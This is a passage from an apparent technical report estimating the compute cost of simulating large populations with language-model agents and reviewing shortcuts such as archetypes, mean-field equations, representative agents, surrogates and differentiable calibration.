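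Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4. One simulated year would take about 2.5 times as many operations, and 1,000 runs would take about 2,500 times as many. A single run would take 10,000 A100s six months at their full speed for language models.

The bill would be similarly large. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, lists DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the cheaper models on its price list, at $0.28 per million input tokens and $0.42 per million output tokens. The example uses 2.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens, so one run would cost between $740 million and $1.1 billion, depending on the share of output tokens. An ensemble of 1,000 runs would cost roughly a trillion dollars. Any company buying on that scale would negotiate a discount or run its own hardware, but it would need to save a very large fraction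 of the list price to make such simulations affordable.

Memory is a tighter limit than it was for the rule-based agents. While a language model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token. For Llama-3-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, these take about 130 kilobytes per token, or 130 megabytes for an agent with a 1,000-token prompt. An 80-gigabyte processor that already holds the model has room for fewer than 500 such agents at a time. The simulator therefore has to run the population in batches, discard each batch's intermediate results, and process each agent's history again for the next decision.

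Adding processors would remove only some of the delay. If the model takes ten seconds to answer, simulating 8,760 consecutive hours takes at least a day. If the agents hold a ten-turn conversation every hour, the simulation takes ten days, because each turn has to wait for the one before it.

### How many tokens does a simulated person use?

The figure of 1,000 tokens an hour is probably low for agents that plan and remember in detail. *Generative Agents* (2023), the best-known early experiment, put 25 language-model agents in a small virtual town, where they planned their days, remembered what had happened, spread news and organised activities together. *Affordable Generative Agents* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counted 25.41 million tokens for two simulated days in that town, or about 500,000 per agent per day. That is roughly 21,000 an hour, including the hours of sleep.

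Much of this text came from retrieving memories and planning routine activities. Before each turn of a conversation, the original program retrieved 30 to 45 past events, which took up about 2,000 tokens of the prompt. Yu and colleagues replaced them with a summary of about 100 tokens. Their program also saved the steps of earlier plans, so that it did not have to call the language model again for a routine an agent had already planned, such as getting up in the morning. Together these changes reduced the total to 10.86 million tokens, which is still about 9,000 an hour.

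Estimates of the town's cost differ widely. *Lyfe Agents* (2023) puts it at $2.50 per agent per hour, based on the original authors' remark that the simulation cost "thousands of dollars" and an assumed $2,000 for two days of 16 waking hours each. But Yu and colleagues take the remark to cover the whole study, and their token count supports this reading. OpenAI charged $2 per million tokens for GPT-3.5-Turbo in early 2023, so 25 million tokens would have cost about $50. The *Lyfe Agents* estimate is therefore probably far too high for a single run.

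Model size varies widely too. *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (2026) describes Agentopia, a system in which 100 agents live together for ten simulated years. The system runs mainly on a version of Qwen3.5 with 17 billion active parameters. One of the models that Guan and colleagues trained to imitate a larger one has only 0.6 billion parameters.

The table changes one assumption at a time in the 300-million-agent example.

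| Assumption changed | Operations for one simulated year |
|---|---|
| None: hourly decisions, 1,000 tokens, 10 billion active parameters | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| One decision a day | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| 21,000 tokens per decision, the average in the virtual town | 1 × 10²⁷ |
| 17 billion active parameters | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.6 billion active parameters | 3 × 10²⁴ |

Token count and decision frequency can each change the total by a factor of more than 20. Replacing the 10-billion-parameter model with the smallest one cuts it by a factor of 17. Daily decisions by the smallest model would need about 10²³ operations, well under a hundredth of the computation used to train GPT-4. Hourly decisions by the larger model, with the town's token count, would need 2 × 10²⁷ operations, nearly a hundred times the computation used to train GPT-4.

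Frequency is the easiest of these to reduce, since most people do not reconsider their savings or their vote every hour. A simulator can also use a surrogate in place of the language model, or query the model once for all agents of the same archetype. Chopra and colleagues query by archetype, so the number of queries depends on the number of archetypes and possible actions, not on the number of agents, which is 8.4 million.

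### What researchers have run

Rule-based models exceeded the size of the example long ago. Parker and Epstein's Global-Scale Agent Model (2011) ran on a network of computers and could simulate an epidemic among several billion agents. Axtell's 2016 model of the American private sector has 120 million workers who organise themselves into 6 million firms.

Software has also become faster. Chopra compares conventional programs with AgentTorch, a framework that stores the whole population in large arrays so that a graphics processor can update everyone at once. One simulation of the 8.4 million New Yorkers took 50 hours with conventional software and 5 minutes with AgentTorch. If the time grew in proportion to the population, 300 million agents would take about three hours. Chopra reports an even larger speedup for calibration, from 100,000 hours to 20 minutes. Unlike the figures for a single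 simulation, these are inconsistent, because the two times imply a 300,000-fold improvement and Chopra gives it as 3,000-fold.

Language-model simulations with large populations call the model less often than their population sizes suggest. The clearest example is OASIS (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a simulator of the social networks X and Reddit. Its largest experiment followed true and false news stories among a million ordinary agents and 196 well-connected ones. It ran for 60 steps of three minutes each, or three hours of simulated time. An ordinary agent had a 1% chance of becoming active in each step, so it acted 0.6 times on average, and more than half of the ordinary agents (0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 55%) would never have acted.

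This experiment took up to a week on 24 A100s. If it took the whole week, the simulation ran 56 times slower than real time, and each of the roughly 600,000 activations used 24 seconds of A100 time. At full speed, an A100 can do the arithmetic for a 1,000-token decision by a 10-billion-parameter model in less than a tenth of a second. Longer prompts may explain part of the gap, and so may time spent waiting, storing posts and choosing which ones to recommend to each agent. A real system would therefore take longer to perform the estimated 5 × 10²⁵ operations than the peak speed of its processors implies, but the estimate gives little indication of how much longer.

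Smaller experiments with the same simulator, all on four A100s, took 0.33 minutes per step for 100 agents, 0.83 for 1,000 and 15 for 10,000. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 agents therefore increased the time per step 18-fold. Computing time that should in theory grow in proportion to the number of agents may grow faster in practice, perhaps because each agent has more to read on a busier forum.

*GenSim* (2024) reports similar times for 100,000 agents. One round took 15,492 seconds, or 4.3 hours, in a simulated job market and 3,024 seconds in a recommendation system. At the job-market simulation's time per agent, one round for 300 million agents would take about 18 months on the same hardware, and a year of hourly rounds would take over four years even for 100,000 agents.

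*AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated city in which over 10,000 agents work, shop, travel and talk to one another. Each agent has about 500 interactions a day with other agents or its surroundings, carried by a distributed engine with its own messaging system. The experiments include 5 million interactions, about one day's worth for the full population. An interaction need not involve a separate call to the language model.

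The largest claimed population is the one billion agents in Light Society, a system by Guan and colleagues. They call direct use of a language model at that scale "infeasible", so no agent consults one during the main simulation. Instead, they first used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to simulate about 400,000 encounters per topic, in which one person tries to influence another's opinion. They then trained a small neural network on the results and used it to fill in a table of 900 million answers. The table covers every combination of the two people's profiles and opinions, with 10,000 possible profiles and three possible opinions for each person.

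During the simulation, an agent decides by looking up its entry in the table. In each of 100 rounds, 1% of the 200 million best-connected agents try to influence their contacts, so each of the 200 million acts about once in the whole simulation. The total number of lookups is at most about 3 billion. This is a rule-based simulation that takes little computation, with rules that come from a language model. The model was called once for every 2,500 agents, and about 100,000 agents share each profile. Agents with the same profile and opinion respond identically to the same kind of influencer, whatever has happened to them before.

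| System | Agents | Simulated time | How agents decide | Hardware and running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chopra, New York | 8.4 million | One epidemic simulation | Rules | 5 minutes with AgentTorch, 50 hours conventionally |
| *Generative Agents* | 25 | 2 days | Language model, about 500,000 tokens per agent per day | Commercial model over the internet |
| Piao and colleagues, AgentSociety | Over 10,000 | About 1 day | Language model, about 500 interactions per agent per day | Distributed engine |
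| *GenSim*, job market | 100,000 | 1 round | Language model | 4.3 hours |
| Yang and colleagues, OASIS | 1 million | 3 hours | Language model, about 0.6 activations per agent | 24 A100s, up to a week |
| Guan and colleagues, Light Society | 1 billion | 100 rounds | Table lookup, with no language-model calls during the run | – |

Work in 2026 has mostly focused on running agents for longer and improving their memories rather than on simulating larger populations. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) studies ten separate worlds of 50 agents each. The agents write their own memories and choose which others to message. The worlds ran for about 700 simulated hours in total, or 35,000 agent-hours. The 300-million-agent example has 75 million times as many agent-hours.

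By the same measure, Agentopia's 100 agents cover about 8.8 million agent-hours in their ten simulated years, nearly three times as many as the million agents in OASIS. *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* tests how much of this an individual researcher could reproduce. It scales the simulation down to five agents and a model with 8 billion parameters, and aims to simulate one year on a home graphics card. Two of the three runs completed the year, and the third stopped after 50 weeks because it reached the model's limit on input text. In all three runs, about 10% of the activity records contained no response.

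Small studies can be affordable. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) puts one run with a thousand language-model agents at tens of dollars and tens of hours. But the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that even three agents like those in the virtual town are demanding to run, and it describes large simulations as a compromise between computing power, running time, the number of agents and how accurately each one behaves.

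### How many runs are enough?

All this computation is repeated for every run in the ensemble, and the number of runs needed depends on the question. Averages over a large population may need very few. When Guan and colleagues ran their billion-agent simulation five times with different random numbers, the shares of agents holding each opinion varied by less than 0.01% of their value, because random differences between individuals average out in a population that large. In *GenSim*, by contrast, small samples of simulated users gave noticeably different results each time.

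A large population doesn't always remove the effect of chance. If one infected traveller arrives in a city of 10 million, the outbreak may end with that person or reach everyone, much as it did among Ana's friends. Chance matters most in the first few infections, when the size of the city makes no difference. Estimating how often a single case becomes an epidemic therefore takes many runs, even with a billion agents.

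Safety questions are often of this second kind, because they concern events that should almost never happen. If a disaster has a probability of 1 in 1,000 per run, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 independent runs will all miss it. To claim with 95% confidence that the probability is at most 1 in 1,000, a modeller needs about 3,000 independent runs without a disaster, and to claim that it is at most 1 in a million, about 3 million.

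The runs in an ensemble don't depend on one another, so a modeller with enough processors can do them all at once. With rule-based agents, 3,000 runs of the 300-million-person year would take nearly five days on one A100 at peak speed, or a few minutes on 3,000. The same ensemble with language-model agents would take about 1.6 × 10²⁹ operations, nearly 8,000 times as many as GPT-4's training. A verifier would have to repeat the ensemble for each action the AI system proposes and for each set of parameters consistent with the evidence.

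## When can groups or averages replace individual agents?

A modeller can reduce the computation a simulated population needs by computing fewer decisions. The mildest approximation is to simulate a sample of the people and scale up the results. Stronger ones use one agent or one decision to represent a group, replace each person's contacts with the population average, or treat a whole economy as one consumer. These approximations work when the details they discard average out.

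### Simulating a sample

Simulating only a sample of the agents loses little accuracy if the agents never affect one another. *GEPOC Parameters* (2025) describes a model of the Austrian population in which people are born, move and die independently. Simulating one in ten people and multiplying the results by ten gives almost the same results as simulating everyone.

Small groups can vanish, however, when each agent represents many people. *GEPOC ABM, Generic Population Concept* (2025) gives the example of 1,000 people in 100 age groups of ten. At one agent per 100 people, each group should have 0.1 agents, which ordinary rounding turns into zero, so the model has no population. *The impact of social influence in Australian real-estate* (2020) simulates one household for every hundred in Sydney and finds similar results at one per 50 and one per 200. At about one per 1,000, the foreign investors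 would disappear because they would amount to less than one agent.

Sampling is riskier when agents interact. *Eco3S* (2026) compares 200 and 10,000 agents in a simulated historical society where the closure of a canal drives away the people who depend on it and leaves fewer recruits for a rebellion. The larger simulation fluctuated less, but it ended earlier and had a clear break in 1657, so the two differed in more than noise.

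Mittal, Juneja and Agrawal (2022), in *Agent based simulators for epidemic modelling*, tried to reproduce a 12.8-million-agent COVID-19 model of Mumbai with only 1 million agents. Multiplying the smaller model's results by 12.8 worked when the outbreak began with thousands of cases. But when the full model began with 128 cases, the smaller one began with only ten, so chance had a much larger effect and the scaled results were too low in the early phase.

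Mittal and colleagues' solution starts both cities with the same 100 cases. For about 35 days the two outbreaks look alike, since infectious people rarely meet anyone who has already had the disease. After that, the small city runs out of susceptible people too early. It has 12.8 times as many infections on day 35 as on day 21.5, so they take its curve from day 21.5 onward, multiply it by 12.8, and attach it to the first 35 days. If the real lockdown starts on day 40, they rerun the small city with a lockdown 13.5 days earlier, on day 26.5. The combined curve closely matches the full simulation. Half a million agents were also enough, but the errors grew in smaller cities.

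### One agent for many identical people

Each household in the Sydney model represents a hundred households. If a group's members really are identical, a modeller can simulate them together and lose only the record of which member did what. Suppose 10,000 identical people each have a 10% chance of staying at home today. On average 1,000 stay at home, and the number is usually within 60 of that. The computer can draw this number once from a binomial distribution instead of making 10,000 separate draws.

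If 100 agents instead each make one decision for 100 people, the average is still 1,000, but the usual range is ten times wider, from about 400 to 1,600, because people who in reality decide separately now act together.

Group members who start out identical also tend to diverge. Once some have caught a disease or spent their savings, the modeller has to split the group or accept an error.

### Archetypes

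An archetype is a looser grouping, whose members share the traits that matter for a decision but can still choose differently. Chopra and colleagues use archetypes in AgentTorch to simulate the behaviour of 8.4 million New Yorkers with a language model in their COVID-19 study. They group agents by traits such as age group, gender and income band. For each archetype, they give the language model a description of the person, the number of new cases, the length of the pandemic and any stimulus payment, and ask whether this person would, for example, go to work. They repeat the question several times and treat the share of "yes" answers as a probability. Every agent then makes its own random draw with that probability.

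With K archetypes and A possible actions, the program needs K × A probabilities. This takes K × A queries, or K × A × M if it repeats each query M times. For example, six age groups, two genders and ten income bands make 120 archetypes. Querying each archetype three times about each of two actions takes 720 queries, however many agents the simulation contains.

Chopra and colleagues used 400 queries to GPT-3.5 to cover one weekly decision for the whole population of New York. They do not give the number of archetypes, but they asked each question three times, so there were probably about 130. Chopra puts the cost of 90 simulated steps at $500.

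The first test compared the simulated willingness to work with official employment data for the city's five boroughs. The match improved as the prompts included more about the disease and the payments, but the correlation was positive in only three boroughs, which together have about 5 million people. The second test compared forecasts of unemployment and infections from three versions of the model. The table gives mean squared errors, so lower is better.

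| How agents decide | Agents simulated | Error for unemployment | Error for infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archetypes | 8.4 million | 24.6 | 95 |
| Fixed rules | 8.4 million | 41.1 | 2,915 |
| A separate language-model query for each agent | 300, scaled up | 57.0 | 4,312 |

Chopra and colleagues conclude that a model needs both adaptive behaviour and the full population. Their comparison with fixed rules supports the need for adaptive behaviour. The comparison with the 300-agent version is weak evidence for needing the full population, because each of the 300 agents stands for 28,000 people and one simulated infection counts as 28,000 cases. Nobody ran the simulation with all 8.4 million agents queried individually, so the study does not measure how much accuracy is lost by grouping them. GPT-3.5 may also have been trained on text about the pandemic, as Chopra and colleagues acknowledge.

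Drawing each person's choice separately also discards the connections between those choices. Chopra lists this as an open problem, because households decided together how to spend stimulus money and when to isolate. If each partner in a couple has a 50% chance of staying at home, independent draws put both partners out in a quarter of couples. If one partner always stays with the children, both are never out at once, although half of all adults are at home in either case.

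The same thing happens over time, because the New York prompt does not include what a person did the week before. If each person in an archetype has an independent 50% chance of staying at home each week, fewer than one in 1,000 stays at home for ten weeks running. In a real city, the same half of the people might stay at home every week, and the disease would have far fewer ways to reach them. The modeller can add last week's choice to the list of traits, but this doubles the number of archetypes. Ten such yes-or-no traits would multiply it by 1,024.

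Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *APS*, add checks to a similar method. In each round, their program queries selected representatives and estimates each remaining agent's answer from the representatives most similar to it. It queries the most unusual agents directly so that it does not assign them a majority view. It also audits a random sample of the estimates. If estimated support for an option is 40% and the audit finds 45%, the program raises the reported total by 5 percentage points.

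In a simulation of 10 million agents responding to eight rounds of news about a chemical attack, this approach took about 210,000 calls instead of the 80 million needed to query every agent in every round, a 381-fold reduction. The final distribution of opinions differed from the full simulation's by a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.094, where zero means no difference. This gap is noticeable, about as large as that between a 50–50 split and an 83–17 split if the calculation uses base-2 logarithms. The audit also corrects only the reported totals, while the uncorrected individual answers go into the next round's prompts. Zheng and colleagues claim only to approximate the full language-model simulation, which may itself be wrong about people.

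### From individual infections to an equation

The mean-field approximation replaces each agent's particular contacts with the average state of the population. For example, in a city of N people, S are susceptible and I are infectious. Each infectious person meets β people a day, chosen at random from the whole city, and infects those who are susceptible. Infectious people recover at a rate γ per day, so they stay infectious for 1/γ days on average.

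A random contact is susceptible with probability S/N, so the city can expect β × S × I / N new cases a day. If s and i are the susceptible and infectious fractions of the population, then

ds/dt = −β s i

di/dt = β s i − γ i.

The equations are approximate because of the product s × i. S and I vary from run to run, and the exact expected number of new cases depends on the average of S × I, but the equations multiply the average of S by the average of I. The difference is the covariance, which measures how much S and I vary together. In a large, well-mixed outbreak, S and I each typically vary by around √N by chance, so the covariance is around N while the product is around N². In a city of a million, the relative error is roughly one part in a million.

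Thomas Kurtz proved in 1970 that the approximation becomes exact as the population, N, grows. Over a fixed period, such as 200 days, the probability that the random model ever differs from the equations by more than a fixed margin, such as one percentage point, falls to zero. This holds if the starting fractions settle towards fixed values as N increases. The typical gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so it is ten times smaller in a city 100 times larger. The basic theorem describes a limit, so a proof about a particular city would also need an error bound for a population of that size.

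### An outbreak that dies out

The reproduction number, R = β/γ, is the average number of people that one case infects when everybody else is susceptible. Suppose R is 2. If r is the fraction of people who have recovered, then dr/dt = γi, and dividing the first equation by this gives ds/dr = −2s. Since almost everyone is susceptible at the start, s = e^(−2r). At the end nobody is infectious, so the fraction z who have had the disease satisfies

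z = 1 − e^(−2z).

The solution is about 0.80. According to the equations, 80% of the city catches the disease.

Now start the random model with one case. This person infects others at rate β and recovers at half that rate, so the next event is an infection with probability 2/3 and a recovery with probability 1/3. Let q be the probability that the outbreak dies out early. A recovery ends it at once. An infection leaves two cases, and both of their chains of infection must die out. Therefore

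q = 1/3 + (2/3)q².

The solutions are 1/2 and 1, and the smaller one is correct for an outbreak that can grow. So about half of all runs end after a few cases, while the rest reach about 80% of the city. The average is 40%, but hardly any run ends near it.

This does not contradict Kurtz's theorem, because one case in 10 million people is a starting fraction of almost zero, and if the equations start at exactly zero, they stay there. With ten initial cases, the chance that every chain of infection dies out is 1 in 1,024, so the equations soon become reliable as the number of initial cases grows.

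The chance that an outbreak dies out also depends on how much the infectious period varies between patients, which the equations omit. If every patient is infectious for exactly the same length of time, the chance falls from 50% to about 20%, even though β and γ are unchanged, R is still 2 and a large outbreak still reaches 80%.

### Clusters, small groups and tipping points

The equations also assume that infectious people keep meeting new people. Suppose the first patient infects the other two members of a three-person household, and none of the three infects anyone else. The outbreak ends at three cases, but a modeller who measured R from first patients would put it at 2 and expect 80% of the city to fall ill.

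Clustering, the tendency of a person's contacts to know each other, has a milder version of this effect. If Ben infects both Cal and Dia, who know each other, meetings between Cal and Dia cannot produce a new case. Itkin compared mean-field equations with simulated epidemics on several kinds of network. The equations were accurate where everyone could meet everyone and less accurate where each person had the same limited number of contacts. They failed near the threshold at which an epidemic can just spread, both on a network with a few extremely well-connected people and on a real Facebook network.

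Averages can also hide a tipping point. Suppose ten banks each hold £1 billion in cash. If customers withdraw £1.5 billion from one and £0.5 billion from each of the others, the average withdrawal is £0.6 billion. A model of the average bank would show no problem, although one bank cannot pay all its customers.

The average over many runs can describe a state that doesn't last in any single run. Itkin re-examines a model in which agents choose between two opinions after seeing what others think. If m is the difference between the two opinions' shares, an agent joins the majority with probability ½(tanh(bm) + 1), where b is how strongly the majority influences agents. When b is below 1, the population returns to an even split. When b is 1.2, it settles at about 83% to 17%, and which opinion ends up in the majority is random. The average over many runs is then 50–50, and a mean-field equation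 that starts at exactly 50–50 stays there, but any small imbalance moves a population away from that state.

### What agents perceive and remember

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* proposes a way to predict, before running a simulation, whether an average will be good enough to replace individual agents. Itkin replaces each language-model agent with a formula of 2 to 12 adjustable numbers, fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand of the language model's answers. The formula needs so little computation that a laptop can simulate a large society. Itkin argues that how well a single average agent can stand in for that society depends mainly on what each agent perceives.

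| What an agent perceives | Example | Error of one average agent as the population grows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal for everybody | OASIS with a Reddit-style ranking of popular posts | Shrinks in proportion to 1/√N | None needed |
| A signal shared within a community | OASIS with a feed based on interests | Levels off, at a lower value if there are more communities | A separate average for each community |
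| Only its own contacts | AgentSociety; the town in *Generative Agents* | Depends on the network and may grow | Equations that track pairs of contacts |

Memory is the second part of the classification. If agents act on an accumulated history, the equations need past values as well as today's average. When Itkin gave DeepSeek's language model a record of earlier conversations, those conversations had about half as much influence on its next opinion as the current conversation did, and only the last few mattered.

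Replacing people with their average can give the wrong result even when their mistakes are independent. Suppose 4% of a town is ill, but half the residents believe the figure is 2% and the other half believe it is 6%. Residents stay at home if they believe it is 5% or more. A model that uses only the average belief, 4%, predicts that everyone goes out, when in fact half the town stays in. This error remains however large the town is, because the decision to stay at home depends nonlinearly on belief.

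Itkin tested the classification on contact networks kept back from the fitting, and all three predicted error trends held. A second test used formulas fitted to DeepSeek's decisions in EconAgent, a simulated economy where households choose each month whether to work and how much to spend. For spending, all five predictions held. For work, two failed because the error stayed at 0.018 instead of shrinking as the population grew from 100 to 3,200. Itkin afterwards traced this to a strongly curved response, whose size matched the error. The main predictions held in twelve of thirteen further sets of answers, which came from models by five companies.

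AgentTorch falls into two rows of the table. In its New York study, agents decide whether to isolate using information they all share, so archetypes suit these decisions, and Itkin found that the error shrank as the number of archetypes grew. But the disease spreads through each person's own contacts. A well-mixed model, in which anyone can meet anyone, over-predicted the epidemic's peak, mainly because it left out the clustering of contacts rather than because a few people had very many contacts. A modeller can therefore use one decision for a whole group but should still simulate who meets whom. Even the shared decisions would become unreliable if people responded to their friends' illnesses, as Dia did when she heard about Ben. Itkin used DeepSeek's answers instead of GPT-3.5's, so the test explains why archetypes can work but does not check the New York forecasts.

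The other cases also show where an average is safe. In the *Generative Agents* town, news of a party reached 13 of the 25 residents. Itkin's formula gave 11.4 when each resident was assumed to have about six acquaintances, whereas a well-mixed version gave all 25. The formula's result depended heavily on the network, ranging from about 7 with four acquaintances each to 19 with ten.

Reproducing an aggregate pattern may also prove very little. EconAgent reproduces Okun's law, the link between output and unemployment, but Itkin obtained an almost perfect version of it from agents who decided at random whether to work, because output in that model is nearly a linear function of the number of people working. A language model's limitations can look like a social law. Groups of GPT-4o agents lose the ability to reach consensus above a certain size, but Itkin found that this was because the model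 missed small majorities in long lists. The limit disappeared when the prompt included the count.

Small errors can also build up. If each step of a simulation multiplies existing errors by 0.9 and adds a new error of 0.001, the total never exceeds 0.01. If each step multiplies them by 1.1 instead, the bound on the total exceeds 1 after 50 steps, which is uninformative for a share of the population because a share always lies between 0 and 1.

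Itkin calls the general classification a heuristic, although parts of it have proofs for simple cases. The tests did not run the original simulations with the language models those simulations used. Itkin wrote down the predictions in advance but saved each one together with its result, so the files don't show which came first. The classification is a useful first check on a proposed shortcut, but a verifier would need a proven limit on the error.

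### A whole economy as one person

Macroeconomic models often treat all consumers as one representative agent, who receives the economy's total income and chooses the best available combination of goods. This leaves out all differences between people and all trade among them. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argued that the representative agent deserved "a decent burial".

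Kirman's first objection was that a crowd of rational consumers need not behave like one rational consumer. Hugo Sonnenschein, Gérard Debreu and Rolf Mantel had shown in the 1970s that total demand inherits only three general properties from individuals. It changes continuously with prices, it depends only on relative prices, and the value of what people want to buy equals the value of what they want to sell. Otherwise it can take almost any form, so a market can have several equilibria or unstable ones. Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch later showed that this remains true even if everyone has the same tastes and almost the same income.

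A population is sometimes easier to model as a whole when its members differ more. If every buyer stops buying at £10, total demand falls to zero at that price, but if their limits range from £5 to £15, it falls gradually. Kirman describes results by Werner Hildenbrand and Jean-Michel Grandmont in which a wide spread of incomes or tastes makes total demand well behaved. This still does not make the population equivalent to one typical person.

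A representative agent can also respond wrongly to a change in policy. Suppose a rich household spends 20p of each extra pound and a poor household spends 90p. If the government moves £1,000 from the rich household to the poor one, total spending rises by £700. The representative agent's income is the same as before, so the model predicts no change in spending.

Kirman also objects that when a representative-agent model fails a test, the fault may lie in either its theory of behaviour or the assumption of a single agent. US consumption, for example, varies less than one popular theory of saving predicts for a single long-lived household. Kirman cites a model by Richard Clarida that produces this smoother pattern with people who all follow the theory but differ in age.

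Later work found similar problems. An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, simulated people who could not fully insure themselves and who either worked or did not. A single household could reproduce the same totals only if its preferences changed over time or broke the usual assumption that each extra unit of consumption or leisure matters less than the last. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, show that an agent whose preferences have the same structure as the population's exists only under very strict conditions. One is that each extra unit a person receives adds the same amount of satisfaction.

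Kirman cites Thomas Stoker's finding that the construction makes some sense if people base their decisions only on economy-wide figures or all react to a change in the same way. The first condition closely resembles the single shared signal in Itkin's table.

A representative agent's preferences can be a poor measure of harm even when the agent predicts every total correctly. Kirman reports an example by Michael Jerison with two people and two economic situations. The representative agent's choices always match the pair's combined choices, but it prefers the first situation while both people prefer the second. If a safety specification measured welfare by the representative agent's preferences, a verifier could approve an action that left everybody worse off.

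## Can a learned model stand in for the simulation?

Grouping people reduces the computation needed for each run, but a modeller still has to find parameter values that fit the data, and this calibration often takes more computation than the runs that answer the question. Trying ten values for each of ten parameters gives ten billion combinations, which is the P in the cost formula. The simulated year with 300 million people takes a little over two minutes on an A100 at peak speed, so running every combination once would take more than 40,000 years, and running each a hundred times to average out chance would take more than four million.

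Even small models can take a long time to calibrate. In *Agent-Based Model Calibration using Machine Learning Surrogates*, Lamperti, Roventini and Sani (2017) give the example of a model with five parameters that runs in five seconds. Testing every combination of ten values per parameter takes about six days on one processor core, and twenty values per parameter take six months. Adding a sixth parameter with twenty values raises that to more than ten years. More efficient searches can still need thousands of runs. Chopra's figure of 100,000 hours for calibrating a conventional model of New York equals 2,000 runs of 50 hours each. Lamperti and colleagues say that large macroeconomic models are usually poorly calibrated, largely because of the computing time.

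### Training a surrogate

A surrogate is a cheaper model trained to reproduce the outputs of an expensive simulation. Lamperti and colleagues build one like this:

1. Choose a large pool of parameter settings, spread over the allowed ranges.
2. Run the real simulation on a few of them and measure how well each output fits the data.
3. Train a machine-learning model to predict the fit from the parameters.
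4. Predict the fit of every setting left in the pool, and run the simulation on a few more.
5. Retrain with the new results, and repeat until the budget of runs is spent.
6. Test the surrogate on settings that played no part in its training.

In step 4, a modeller who wants a surrogate that is accurate everywhere should add runs where its error is high. Lamperti and colleagues wanted to find the settings that fit, less than 1% of the possibilities, so they mostly added runs at settings that the surrogate predicted would fit. Their surrogate is a series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Trees can represent sudden jumps, such as a tipping point, whereas kriging, a popular alternative, assumes that the output changes smoothly and works poorly with more than about 20 parameters.

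They tried the method on a stock-market model by William Brock and Cars Hommes, in which traders switch between forecasting strategies according to recent profits. A setting counted as a fit if a statistical test found no significant difference between its daily returns and two years of real returns on the S&P 500 share index. With 2,500 training runs, a surrogate trained on the degree of fit found almost 95% of the settings that fit, and one trained only on whether each setting fit found about 75%. Predictions were 500 times faster than the simulation, and 3,750 times faster for a model of economic growth with 50 firms.

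These speedups leave out the time spent on the training runs. If each run of the simulation takes five seconds, 2,500 training runs take three and a half hours. At a speedup of 3,750, the surrogate could then check a million settings in 22 minutes, while the simulation would need 58 days, so the surrogate would save far more time than its training runs take. The main tests also used the same random numbers in every run, so they did not measure how chance affects the fit. Lamperti and colleagues advise users to return to the original simulation near any promising setting.

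*Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models* (2026) combines surrogates with genetic algorithms and particle swarms, two search methods that improve many candidate settings at once.

### Giving each setting a probability

A search for the best-fitting settings can miss quite different settings that fit almost as well. Simulation-based inference gives each setting a probability. Bayes' rule would give these probabilities directly if the modeller knew how likely each setting was to produce the observed data. But for most agent-based models nobody can write down that likelihood, so the modeller can only run the simulation and see what it produces.

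Suppose three people in Ana's network of six fell ill, and the chance of infection at each meeting is unknown. It might be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, which the modeller considers equally likely at first. The modeller runs the simulation 10,000 times with each value and keeps only the runs that end with three cases. On average, 576 runs remain for 0.2, 1,875 for 0.5 and 1,536 for 0.8. Each value's updated probability is its share of the remaining runs, which gives 14%, 47% and 39%. The outbreak makes 0.2 unlikely but hardly helps to distinguish 0.5 from 0.8.

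This method discards 87% of the runs. If the data were a daily epidemic curve instead of a single number, almost no run would match exactly. Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models*, therefore score how far each run misses and train a neural network to generate settings in proportion to

exp(−ℓ(θ, y)) × p(θ).

Here θ is a parameter setting, y is the data, p(θ) is the setting's probability before seeing the data, and ℓ is the average mismatch between the simulation and the data. If two settings start out equally likely and have mismatches of 1 and 3, the closer one ends up e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable. Quera-Bofarull and colleagues prefer a mismatch score to an exact likelihood because every agent-based model is wrong somewhere, which can make ordinary Bayesian inference overconfident. But the resulting probabilities depend on the choice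 of score. Doubling the score would make the closer setting about 55 times as probable, so a verifier could not use these probabilities directly in a guarantee.

### Passing a gradient through a yes-or-no choice

Training that network is faster if the modeller knows how the mismatch changes with each parameter. The modeller can find these slopes, together called the gradient, by moving each parameter slightly up and down, which takes two runs per parameter. Automatic differentiation, which developers use to train neural networks, can get the whole gradient from one run by working out the slope of every operation in the program and combining those slopes with the chain rule. *Differentiable Agent-Based Simulation for Gradient-Guided Simulation-Based Optimization* (2021) proposed building agent-based models from parts that allow this, and Chopra's AgentTorch framework also supports it.

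The obstacle is that agents make yes-or-no choices. Ben catches the disease from Ana because his random number, 0.31, is below the chance of infection, 0.5. If that chance rises to 0.51, he still catches it, so the slope is zero. Nearly every draw gives a slope of zero, although a higher chance means more infections on average.

Modellers get round this by leaving the run alone and smoothing only the slope calculation. Suppose Dia stays at home if her worry reaches a threshold, and let x be her worry minus the threshold. In the run, she stays at home if x is zero or more and otherwise goes out. For the slopes, the program replaces this sudden step with a curve, such as

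S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−kx)).

With k = 10 and x = −0.1, Dia goes out, and the rest of the run treats her as out. But the curve has a value of 0.27 and a slope of about 2 at that point, so the calculation still reflects that slightly more worry would have kept her in. Random draws need a similar trick. The simplest, called the straight-through estimator, computes the slopes as if Ben were half infected, because his chance of infection was 0.5.

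In *Some challenges of calibrating differentiable agent-based models*, Quera-Bofarull, Dyer and colleagues (2023) fitted 11 parameters of an epidemic model with 8.1 million simulated Londoners in about 3,000 runs. A grid with ten values of each parameter would have needed 100 billion. To compute how the output changes with each parameter, the usual method stores every operation and works backwards, which would take 5 terabytes of memory for the whole of England over 300 time steps. Working forwards during the run takes only 18 gigabytes, but the program has to repeat the calculation for each parameter. The test data came from the model itself, so the test shows that the method can recover known settings but gives no evidence that the model describes London.

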